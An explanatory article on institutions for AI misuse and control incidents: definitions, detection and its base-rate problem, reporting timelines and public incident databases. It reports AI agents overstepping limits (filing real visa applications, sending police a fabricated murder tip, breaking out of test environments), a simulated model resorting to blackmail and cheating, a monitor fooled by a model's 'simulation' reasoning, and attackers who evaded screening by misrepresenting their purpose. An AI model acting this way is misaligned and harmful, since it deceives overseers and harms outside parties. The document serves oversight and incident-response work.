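# Crisis response institutions for AI misuse incidents: reporting, rapid response and mediation of disputes

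## What an AI misuse incident is and who responds to it

An AI misuse incident is an event in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm and succeeds or nearly succeeds. The harm may be fraud, a break-in to a computer network, a forged video of a political candidate or the surveillance of dissidents. Crisis response means noticing the misuse, telling an authority, stopping the harm, establishing what happened, warning others who may be next and settling who owes what to whom. Aviation, nuclear power and computer security have had institutions for much of this work for decades. For AI, the pieces are recent and scattered across the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California and New York, voluntary federal guidance in the United States, and public databases of incidents.

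One example is a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, includes it in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) among the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A case like this does not require the model to malfunction. According to Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), a scam that relies on a deepfake can likewise be misuse even if the tool that generated it functioned as designed.

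### Misuse, control incidents, malfunctions and cyberattacks

In a control incident, an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act on its own) takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaks limits its operator set, so there is no culprit of this kind. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one from Anthropic's testing. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them.

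In a malfunction, the system does its job badly. For example, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated legal errors, but nobody meant to mislead the court and no agent escaped its limits. Atherton and McGregor use this case to show editors how to title an entry.

An ordinary cyberattack has a culprit, but AI plays no part in causing the harm. For example, an intruder might use a stolen password to log in to a hospital network and copy patient records. An attack or leak does not become an AI incident just because the victim works on AI. If a company's AI programme leaks employee data through conventional access controls, Atherton and McGregor leave the leak out of their database, because AI was the programme's purpose but did not cause the harm.

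An event can belong to more than one of these classes. An intruder who uses a model to break into a network commits a cyberattack and also causes a misuse incident. When an attacker manipulates a customer-support chatbot into handing over someone's account, the attacker has misused the chatbot, but the company has also given it unsafe authority. The classes are still worth separating because responders need to do different things in each case. After misuse, they have to find a person who may already have moved to another company's model. Whoever was running the agent in a control incident usually has the evidence and can shut the agent down.

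### The US federal definitions

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) put the control incident into official guidance. They follow the current administration in writing "super intelligence" (SI) where most people write AI. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The actions may occur during development, evaluation or use, and they count whether or not they affect anyone outside.

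A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Both definitions are based on control, so an agent that escapes its limits but damages nothing has caused a full incident under the federal guidance. A definition based on harm would count the same episode as a near miss at most.

The definition of a control incident excludes misuse because it covers only "uninstructed" actions, which neither the agent's operator nor any adversarial source directed. A footnote applies this rule to two kinds of attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants commands in material that the model will read. In an intentionally backdoored model, someone has tampered with the model beforehand so that it misbehaves when triggered. NIST, NSA and CISA class the resulting actions as instructed, and so do not treat them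 as the primary cause of a control incident. Pure misuse fits the definition even less, because the model simply does what its users ask, as when people behind a fraudulent app request help and get it. However, an agent working for a criminal might go beyond the criminal's orders, and on a natural reading those extra acts could meet the definition even though the rest of the operation would not.

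The exclusion follows from the guidance's purpose. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and the agencies wanted a term for something that cybersecurity law did not already cover. They explain that a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. The guidance has no category for misuse incidents, in which the AI system is the instrument, as when a developer discovers a fraud ring among its customers.

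The White House has taken a wider view. Its new Super Intelligence Force is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways users get round a model's safeguards), and in October it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for laboratories to flag incidents, as Hoefer reports. This work covers at least some misuse, but the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

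### Definitions built on harm

Two general definitions do take in misuse. The first comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to harm. They list four kinds of harm:

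- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

"Use" explicitly includes intentional misuse, and harm to property includes financial loss, so an AI-assisted fraud that takes someone's money is an incident.

This breadth puts fraudsters, faulty tools and runaway agents under one heading. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, a control incident under the federal definition. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the same events to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. Both descriptions are defensible,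 but anyone who wants to count misuse separately has to re-sort such entries.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, uses the second definition. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm is "alleged" because the editors do not rule on the facts. A system is "implicated" if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it.

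The two definitions differ on whether an event that caused no harm can be an incident. Perset and Aranda use "incident" only for actual harm and classify events that could plausibly have led to harm, including near misses, as "hazards". The database counts near harm as an incident if something independent of the system prevented the harm. The table applies the three sets of definitions to four cases.

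| Event | NIST, NSA and CISA | Perset and Aranda | Atherton and McGregor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voice-cloning scam takes a victim's savings | Outside the definition | Incident | Incident |
| A bank employee stops the transfer in time | Outside the definition | Hazard | Incident (near harm) |
| The cloning tool's own safeguard blocks the attempt | Outside the definition | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually not an incident |
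| An agent breaks its limits in a test and harms nobody | Control incident | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Incident only if outside intervention averted harm |

Counting unrealised harm lets responders learn from misuse that was stopped in time. The bank employee's intervention prevented any loss and left a documented method and perhaps a suspect to investigate. If only completed harm counted, the record of incidents would omit that case and most of what a developer stops early. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, observe that mature high-risk industries formally collect near misses as part of detection, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

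A broad definition also covers much that is not an event. OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) is a monitor entry about laboratory simulations in which a model under pressure resorted to blackmail and cheating. No real-world harm occurred. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that two years after the AI Incident Database launched, its review queue held a backlog of risks that nobody could tie to a particular event. The database now files such material as "issues". Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty to report may also burden both companies and the authorities that must read the reports, though they cite the counter-argument that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in aggregate.

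*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adopts a working definition that includes near misses, and notes that there was no consensus on a definition as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still listed the question as open. Legislators have set their own definitions. The EU's "serious incident" requires actual harm, while the "critical safety incident" of California and New York also includes some events that only raise the risk of harm. For misuse, the case for counting near misses seems strong, provided they are labeled separately. The database's test is more workable because it requires a specific event and a specific intervention, but it generally excludes attempts that a built-in safeguard defeated, which may be a developer's best early warning.

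### What each actor can see and do

The developer, the organisation that trains the model, can see requests and responses that pass through its own service. It can close accounts, strengthen safeguards and pass intelligence to others. Anthropic reports doing all three, though it says it shares intelligence only "where appropriate", which leaves much to the company's judgement. A developer cannot track what happens to its model's output after it leaves the service. If the model is open-weight, meaning its parameters are public, the developer also cannot see how others use their copies or withdraw those copies.

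A deployer puts an AI system to use, as a bank does with a chatbot. The deployer knows its customers and their complaints, and it can quickly switch off a feature or lock an account, but it may not know why the model behaved as it did. Atherton and McGregor also count anyone who intentionally used the system as a deployer, including attackers, so the bank and someone who misuses its chatbot could both qualify.

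Affected parties are often the last to learn that AI was involved, even though they encounter the harm first. In one control incident, on 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through a test in which it generated and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide, presenting itself as someone who might know about the case. Anthropic detected the submission in late September and notified the police in early October, according to Hoefer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police then criticised a two-month delay. Most of that time passed before Anthropic detected the submission. The police had the tip throughout, but only Anthropic could trace it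 to a model.

A regulator sees what companies must report by law and what its own investigators can demand. It can issue orders and impose penalties within the limits of its statute. The United States has no general federal AI regulator. Its prosecutors can punish misuse, but they mostly act after the harm, and they do not intend to become a general regulator. In December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in the memo the department promises to prosecute AI misconduct but disclaims the role of "general regulator".

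Computer emergency response teams take reports of intrusions, warn other potential victims and help to restore systems. CISA does much of this work in the United States. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan the agency gave its staff in November for responding swiftly to such threats. These teams are well placed to help when misuse takes the form of a network attack, but they can do much less for the victim of a dating scam. They also cannot see what an attacker asked a model to do unless the developer shares the record.

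AI safety institutes are government bodies that test what models can do, sometimes with the safeguards off. They can warn developers and ministers, but they do not monitor how the public uses the models. Testing also carries risks. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's security testing (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. An institute that would naturally advise in a crisis may therefore also have to answer for its own conduct.

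International bodies have the broadest view of incidents but the least detail about them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on news reports, whose accuracy the OECD does not independently verify. The OECD can supply common terms and a shared record, but it cannot order a company to do anything.

### Six tasks and no single institution

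Responding to a misuse incident involves detecting it, reporting it, containing it, investigating it, alerting others and settling the resulting disputes. These tasks overlap. For example, a developer may close an account before it understands what the account was used for. No single institution performs all six tasks for AI. Sidhu and colleagues find that no one actor can see every potential indicator of harm, so even detection requires several actors. The federal guidance on control incidents covers five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report) but not dispute settlement. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for stronger readiness when safeguards fail and for preparation for severe cross-border incidents. Microsoft has a commercial interest in how governments build that capacity, but the gap it describes is real.

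Responding to a fraud like the dating apps takes several organizations that depend on one another. The developer may notice the fraud first, and may have a choice about whom to tell. It can close the accounts, but app stores have to remove the apps and banks have to freeze the money. Police in the victims' countries investigate, but they need logs that the developer holds, possibly under another country's law. Other developers learn of the group behind the fraud only if someone warns them. A victim who believes the developer acted too slowly can go to court, but may wait years for a ruling.

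## How misuse is detected

AI developers look for misuse on their own services by screening conversations as they happen, searching their logs afterwards and investigating suspicious customers. Victims, police, security firms and government agencies notice the harm first, such as a missing payment or an intruder on a network, and often cannot tell that a model was involved. All of these methods have large gaps, and developers cannot use most of theirs when a model is open-weight.

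### Automated screening and log review

Sidhu and colleagues describe a developer's automated detection as a series of layers. While the model is answering, fast classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless) check the user's request and the model's output. Conversations that they flag go to slower classifiers, which can use more computing power on each one because nobody is waiting for the result. Other programs periodically search the accumulated logs for problems that the live checks cannot recognise. Staff then dismiss false alarms and rank the remaining alerts by severity.

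Live screening can stop a harmful answer before the user receives it, which later review cannot, but it has little context. A request for a polite letter about an overdue payment looks the same whether it comes from a bank or a fraudster, and someone who spreads a harmful task over many requests may never send one that looks alarming. Reviewers can compare those requests later, but only if the developer has kept them, and Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns.

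A search of old logs also tends to find only what its designers thought to look for. Anthropic had this problem with the break-ins during security tests that it disclosed in July 2026, which were control incidents, not misuse. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April.

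That search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, which independently evaluates AI models. The transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, from January. None of the models had tried to hide what they did. People who misuse a model often try to hide it, so log review probably works less well against them.

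### Why rare misuse produces so many false alarms

Attackers are such a small share of an AI service's users that they are hard to pick out even with a very good detector. In a hypothetical example, a service handles ten million conversations a day, of which one in a million is malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones.

| | Malicious conversations | Innocent conversations |
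|---|---|---|
| Total per day | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 or 10 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 0 or 1 | about 9,990,000 |

The chance that a flagged conversation is really malicious follows from Bayes' rule, which divides the true alerts by all alerts:

(0.95 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.00095

About one alert in 1,050 points to a malicious conversation. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, reading a day's alerts takes about 830 hours, or full shifts for just over a hundred people. Between them they would find nine or ten malicious conversations, and most reviewers would go days without seeing one. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time, so attention could easily slip. Sidhu and colleagues expect that balancing sensitivity against the burden of alerts will get harder as AI systems grow.

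Catching more of the malicious conversations hardly helps, because a detector that caught all ten would add only one true alert every other day. Cutting false alarms helps far more, but for half of all alerts to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent conversation in a million, a thousandth of the rate in the example.

Developers can reduce the number of false alerts by adding a second check. Suppose it clears 99% of the innocent conversations that the first detector flagged and keeps 90% of the malicious ones. About 100 false alerts and eight or nine true ones would remain, which one or two people could read in a day. However, this assumes the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. A lecturer who asks how a famous computer virus worked could easily set off both.

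The share of alerts that are genuine also depends on how common the misuse is. If one conversation in 10,000 were malicious, the original detector would produce 950 true alerts a day alongside the same 10,000 false ones, so nearly one alert in eleven would be genuine. Automated screening therefore works better for common abuse, such as bulk fraud, than for rare attempts to cause a catastrophe.

A detector's alerts may be reliable enough for a developer to refuse requests but far too unreliable for it to accuse people. Refusing 10,000 innocent requests a day is a nuisance to about one user in a thousand, but closing 10,000 innocent users' accounts or reporting them to the police would be indefensible.

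Anthropic faced the same problem of scale when it widened its search after finding the January break-in. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work for signs of internet access. This first pass flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%. Reviewing them at five minutes each would have taken one person about 380 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude do it. The search found the same four incidents again, covering seven test runs, and nothing else as severe. Internet access is often harmless, so a flag did not imply wrongdoing, but the ratio of flagged transcripts to incidents gives a sense of how much material a reviewer has to discard.

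Using a model for the review introduces its own errors. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the original break-ins, and those that block actions live reliably did. A set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitors accepted that conclusion. A human attacker's cover story might similarly mislead an automated reviewer, although Anthropic did not test that.

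### Threat investigations and the 2025 espionage campaign

Investigators at a developer can look at a whole account or group of accounts instead of a single conversation. This helps with the base-rate problem because a person running a large operation leaves many weak signals that add up. The best-documented example is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

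In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation that used Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks and collect intelligence. The operators targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Investigators confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. It estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

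Screening each request separately did not stop the campaign from starting, because the operators had misrepresented their purpose and each task looked legitimate on its own. The sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. A smaller or slower campaign might have lasted longer. Over the next ten days, the investigators mapped the operation, closed accounts as they identified them, contacted affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. They used Claude to go through the enormous amount of data.

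Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long it ran unnoticed. It says it improved its classifiers afterwards and started to build prototypes for detecting autonomous attacks earlier, which suggests it was not satisfied with the timing. Detection may also have come too late for some victims. There were signs that the group had already passed its access to their networks to other teams, and closing the Claude accounts would not have removed those teams.

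Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic names no victims and publishes none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other defenders could look for in their own records. It also gives no evidence for attributing the campaign to China. The organisations and authorities it contacted could verify the parts that involved them, but the public has to rely on the company's interpretation of its logs. Interpreting them requires care because Claude often exaggerated its results and occasionally invented data, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work.

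The central claim is still credible, because Anthropic was admitting that a hostile group had used its product successfully, and a company has little reason to invent that. The attribution and the 80–90% estimate deserve more caution, especially since Anthropic argues in the same publication that Claude's abilities make it crucial for cyber defence. Propaganda campaigns are easier to check from outside, because their operators have to publish posts or articles, which researchers can look for even if they never see the prompts.

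Investigations of this kind have become routine. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malicious software and the groups that use it, lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. Shared labels help researchers compare findings. However, as Anthropic acknowledges, each developer sees only its own service. A group that divides its work between two companies' models may therefore look minor to both.

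### What people outside the developer notice

People report many problems that automatic monitors miss. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people, not monitors, had reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. A production incident is a failure in a running service, such as an outage or a fault in its output, so the figure does not measure misuse. The share could well be higher for misuse, because the operator's own instruments show an outage but not a fraud victim's loss. The figure also excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

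Sidhu and colleagues point out that some harms are so spread out that developers and deployers may be able to detect them only through reports from the people affected. These can be bug reports to the deployer, complaints to the police or stories in the press. But someone who sends money to a caller with a relative's voice may never learn that the voice was synthetic. The victim complains to a bank or the police, who have no particular reason to tell the company whose model produced the voice.

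Police can link complaints from different victims if somebody compares them. They usually record the offence as fraud or harassment, and may not note that an AI model was involved unless the form has a field for it. Security firms are better placed to detect network attacks because they monitor their clients' systems and may notice an intruder working faster than a human could. Speed only suggests AI use, however, because ordinary attack software is also fast.

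Academic researchers sometimes find misuse by studying where its output is published. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) links to a peer-reviewed study of 88 websites that host nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images. The researchers found that five companies, led by the network provider Cloudflare, were the main suppliers of the sites' infrastructure. Google, another provider in the study, replied that it could not investigate without the specific domains.

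Governments have few ways of their own to detect misuse. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the authorities that supervise products on the market track incidents across the industry mostly through press reports and public disclosures, so they tend to learn of misuse after somebody else has found it. Cybersecurity and intelligence agencies may see the network side of an attack, with the same limits as a security firm. A state could see more by monitoring conversations with AI models directly, but it would have to read the private messages of a great many people who had done nothing wrong, and it would also face the problem of false alarms.

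### Open-weight models

Nearly all of a developer's methods for detecting misuse require the model to run on the developer's own computers. When someone runs a private copy of an open-weight model, the developer has no requests to screen, no logs to search and no accounts to investigate. The user can also leave out any screening software that came with the model.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should cover every company involved in deploying a model, not just the developer. A business that offers an open-weight model as an online service can screen conversations much as the original developer would. A cloud company that just rents out processors sees far less, perhaps only the customer's name, payments and computing load. If the model runs on the attacker's own machine, perhaps no company can see anything until the output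 reaches a victim, a bank or a social media platform.

Matias and Zhang give an example of misuse that could go unseen. In a June 2026 research demonstration, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself from device to device. The worm changed its strategy as it spread. If someone released a worm of this type, security firms could find traces of it on infected machines, but no developer could spot it by looking through customer accounts.

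Evidence about misuse is also skewed toward closed models, because the detailed case histories come from companies that can monitor their own services. Few documented cases for an open-weight model may mean that few people misuse it, or that nobody can observe the misuse. If better detection drove attackers away from closed services, the developers of those services would find fewer cases even if the total amount of misuse stayed the same.

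### How long detection takes

The false police tip led Hoefer to suggest that an incident has at least three separate timelines. Three dates help measure delay: when the event occurred, when the responsible company detected it, and when the company told the affected party. The best recent evidence comes from control incidents, because Anthropic and the affected public bodies have published or confirmed most of the dates.

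Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers cases in which Claude models ran commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, or got round limits on fetching web pages. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier and says they had minimal real-world impact. They include the visa applications and the false homicide tip. The table compares these two with the January break-in and the espionage campaign, the only misuse case of the four.

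| Event | Occurred | Detected | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | One in May and 19 in August 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 7 October 2026, according to the police |
| Break-in during a security test | January 2026 | August 2026 or soon after | By 9 September 2026 |
| Espionage campaign | Start date not published | Mid-September 2025 | During the ten-day investigation, "as appropriate" |

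*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives the dates of the visa applications, based on a State Department official's account. The first went unnoticed for about four months or more, and Anthropic then took roughly a week or two to contact the department. If Anthropic had caught that May application promptly, it might have prevented the other 19 in August.

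The dates are more exact for the police tip, which the model submitted at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), citing the police department's statement, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the department on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the event and nine more to report it. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic says it notified the department on 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". The discrepancy may be due to a meeting between the company and the police on 8 October.

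Faster notification could therefore have removed only nine of the 81 days. The White House reacted to the disclosures by insisting that companies report incidents immediately. A company cannot report an incident until it knows about it, so a strict deadline would have made little difference here unless Anthropic had also been looking harder for incidents.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, so sending the fabricated tip broke no explicit rule that a simple check might have enforced. The tip website marked the message as spam, which kept it from investigators but also kept the police from noticing that anything odd had happened. Fortune reports that the police found the message in their records only after Anthropic told them about it.

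Outsiders could check these two cases far better than the espionage campaign. The police had their own timestamped copy of the tip, and the State Department could count the applications. Other agencies remain anonymous, partly at their own request and partly because Anthropic did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

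When a company detects an incident, others may not hear of it. Bot Mutiny summarises a control incident at Google in May 2026, when its Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Google did not disclose the incident until the Wall Street Journal approached the company.

Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all of the October cases in testing. This suggests the tools would stop a repeat of the same actions, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar ones. The company seems to recognise this, as it has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It cannot do the same for paying customers whose work depends on the internet, so misuse among them has to be detected while the service is running.

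## What public incident databases record and what they miss

AI misuse that becomes public through a news story, court case or company disclosure may end up in a database of AI incidents. The main ones include the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. They help researchers and policymakers see which kinds of harm recur. However, they contain only what somebody has published, so nobody can tell from them how common misuse is or whether it is getting worse.

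### How cases get in

Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article or a court filing, to the AI Incident Database. Atherton and McGregor call that source a report and tell the database's human editors to keep it separate from the incident, which is the editors' own short account of an event. If five newspapers cover one scam, the editors attach five reports to a single incident number, and any later arrest or lawsuit goes under the same number. A campaign can also have one number, and an attack within it gets a separate one if it has, for example, its own date, victim or consequences.

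AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) describes it as the largest crowdsourced collection of AI incidents. AIAAIC includes cases where a system has drawn public criticism or a government investigation without confirmed harm. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires an event that "becomes public", so misuse that a developer stops quietly does not qualify.

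AIM relies on software instead of editors. The OECD describes five steps:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into events and passes on those with AI topics.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models label each article separately. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
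4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and the type of harm.
5. Software finds the ten most similar summaries already in AIM, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT tracker uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and sort the incidents by risk, cause and severity. The tracker does not collect cases itself, so any gaps in that database carry over into it.

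### From a news story to Incident 1824

On 2 September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam. The ring allegedly created profiles on dating apps from 2022 and took at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 people. Taiwan's Central News Agency covered the indictment under a headline about voice cloning. The AI Incident Database now includes that story as a report under Incident 1824. The database's home page lists the report under 14 November, apparently the day it was entered, 73 days after the indictment.

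Before creating an entry like this, an editor must check that the event is not already in the database and that an AI system was implicated in the harm. The editor then writes a new title. In this case, the editor wrote that the ring "Allegedly Used AI Voice-Changing Software", because an indictment is only an accusation. The editor also avoided the term "voice cloning", probably because Atherton and McGregor reserve it for imitations of a particular person's voice. They also forbid editors to guess which company made a tool, so an entry may not help developers find out whether their own product was involved.

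Editors date an incident by when the harm happened or began, if they can establish that. This scam would probably be dated to 2022, so the 2022 total in a chart of incidents by year could rise in November 2026.

### How much of the record is misuse

The most recent counts come from different dates and measure different things.

| Source | Count | Date | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, highest incident number | 1,828 | 16 November 2026 | No share available for the full set |
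| AI Incident Database, incidents with MIT labels | 988 | July 2026 | 283 (29%) under "malicious actors and misuse" |
| MIT tracker | 1,600 | November 2026 | Malicious actors are the largest group; about half of incidents are intentional |
| AIM | About 19,565 incidents and hazards | Early December 2026 | No separate category |

The highest incident number is a rough total because editors retire duplicates. The first three rows also overlap, so adding them would count some cases more than once.

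The 29% comes from labels that a language model assigned to incidents in the AI Incident Database. It is probably too low, since each incident gets only one main label and some sexual deepfakes, for example, might be labeled as toxic content instead. The same set of labels marks 416 incidents (42%) as intentional. That is probably too high an estimate of misuse, because intentional harm also includes systems designed to be harmful and attacks on AI systems, which CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* distinguishes from misuse. If the labels are roughly right, misuse accounts for between 29% and 42% of those 988 incidents.

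Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 193 of the 283 misuse cases, and disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns account for another 84. The other six involve cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. That number may be low because such cases are rare, but companies also have reasons not to disclose break-ins, and investigators often cannot tell whether an intruder used AI.

### Four ways to classify the same scam

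The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes three classification schemes, one of which has two parts. The table shows how they would probably apply to the Taiwanese scam.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | Who suffered what harm, and its link to an AI system | Financial loss to the victims |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | The system's purpose, its technology and what went wrong technically | Voice alteration; no technical failure |
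| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the harm, whether intentionally, and whether before or after deployment | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | The type of risk, in seven broad groups | Malicious actors and misuse |

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy is a poor fit for misuse because the software may have worked as designed. It is more useful for a crash or a false arrest, where engineers want to know what to repair. The MIT causal taxonomy identifies deliberate harm but does not show whether the victims lost money or privacy. A database can therefore reasonably use several schemes at once.

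Sidhu and colleagues find that no classification scheme covers the whole AI Incident Database. One reason is that the database does not endorse a single scheme, on the view that reasonable people can classify an incident differently. It also leaves classification to the outside groups that contribute the schemes, which have limited staff. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied its first scheme to every incident then in the database. For its second, two people classified each incident independently and others reviewed their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. CSET classified nearly 300 incidents under the second scheme between June 2022 and June 2024, when the work stopped, according to its project documentation (CSET, 2023, later updated by staff).

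Language models can classify incidents much faster than people, which is why the MIT tracker has come closest to full coverage. To check the quality of the classifications, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents. The experts often disagreed about how severe a harm was, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models did at least as well against the labels the experts agreed on after discussion.

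However, four of the eight models did worse than chance at assigning the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human level of agreement on all the schemes. The team had tuned those instructions on the same ten incidents, so this is weak evidence of how the model would do on the other 1,590. The team plans a larger study. The severity scale also misses harm that builds up across many events because it rates incidents individually, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* acknowledges.

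### Why more entries need not mean more danger

The number of entries depends on how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm and how much of that harm reaches a database:

entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

In the hypothetical example below, entries rise while AI becomes safer to use.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 5 |
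| Total harms | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share recorded | 1% | 2% |
| Database entries | 100 | 400 |

Entries quadruple from 100 to 400, even though each use is half as likely to cause harm. Total harm still doubles, which matters to the police and to victims, but the entries overstate that increase. Someone who saw only the two counts could not rule out other explanations, such as a fourfold rise in harm per use with no change in use or recording.

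Aviation can avoid part of this problem because airlines know how far they carry people. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. No equivalent total exists for AI use. The OECD instead compares incidents with the amount of AI news, which measures media attention rather than use. In a presentation, OECD staff reported that the number of reported incidents was rising while their share of AI-related news events stayed stable. The monitor's website now reports that the share has fallen.

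The share of harms recorded also varies widely from place to place. Atherton and McGregor expect English-language reporting, wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events to be overrepresented. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) shows how much an editor's choices affect these counts. The AI Incident Database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, 25 of them about political influence. Fourteen of those 25 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Reports of AI-generated media around an election there had led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. A similar search in another small country might turn up just as many.

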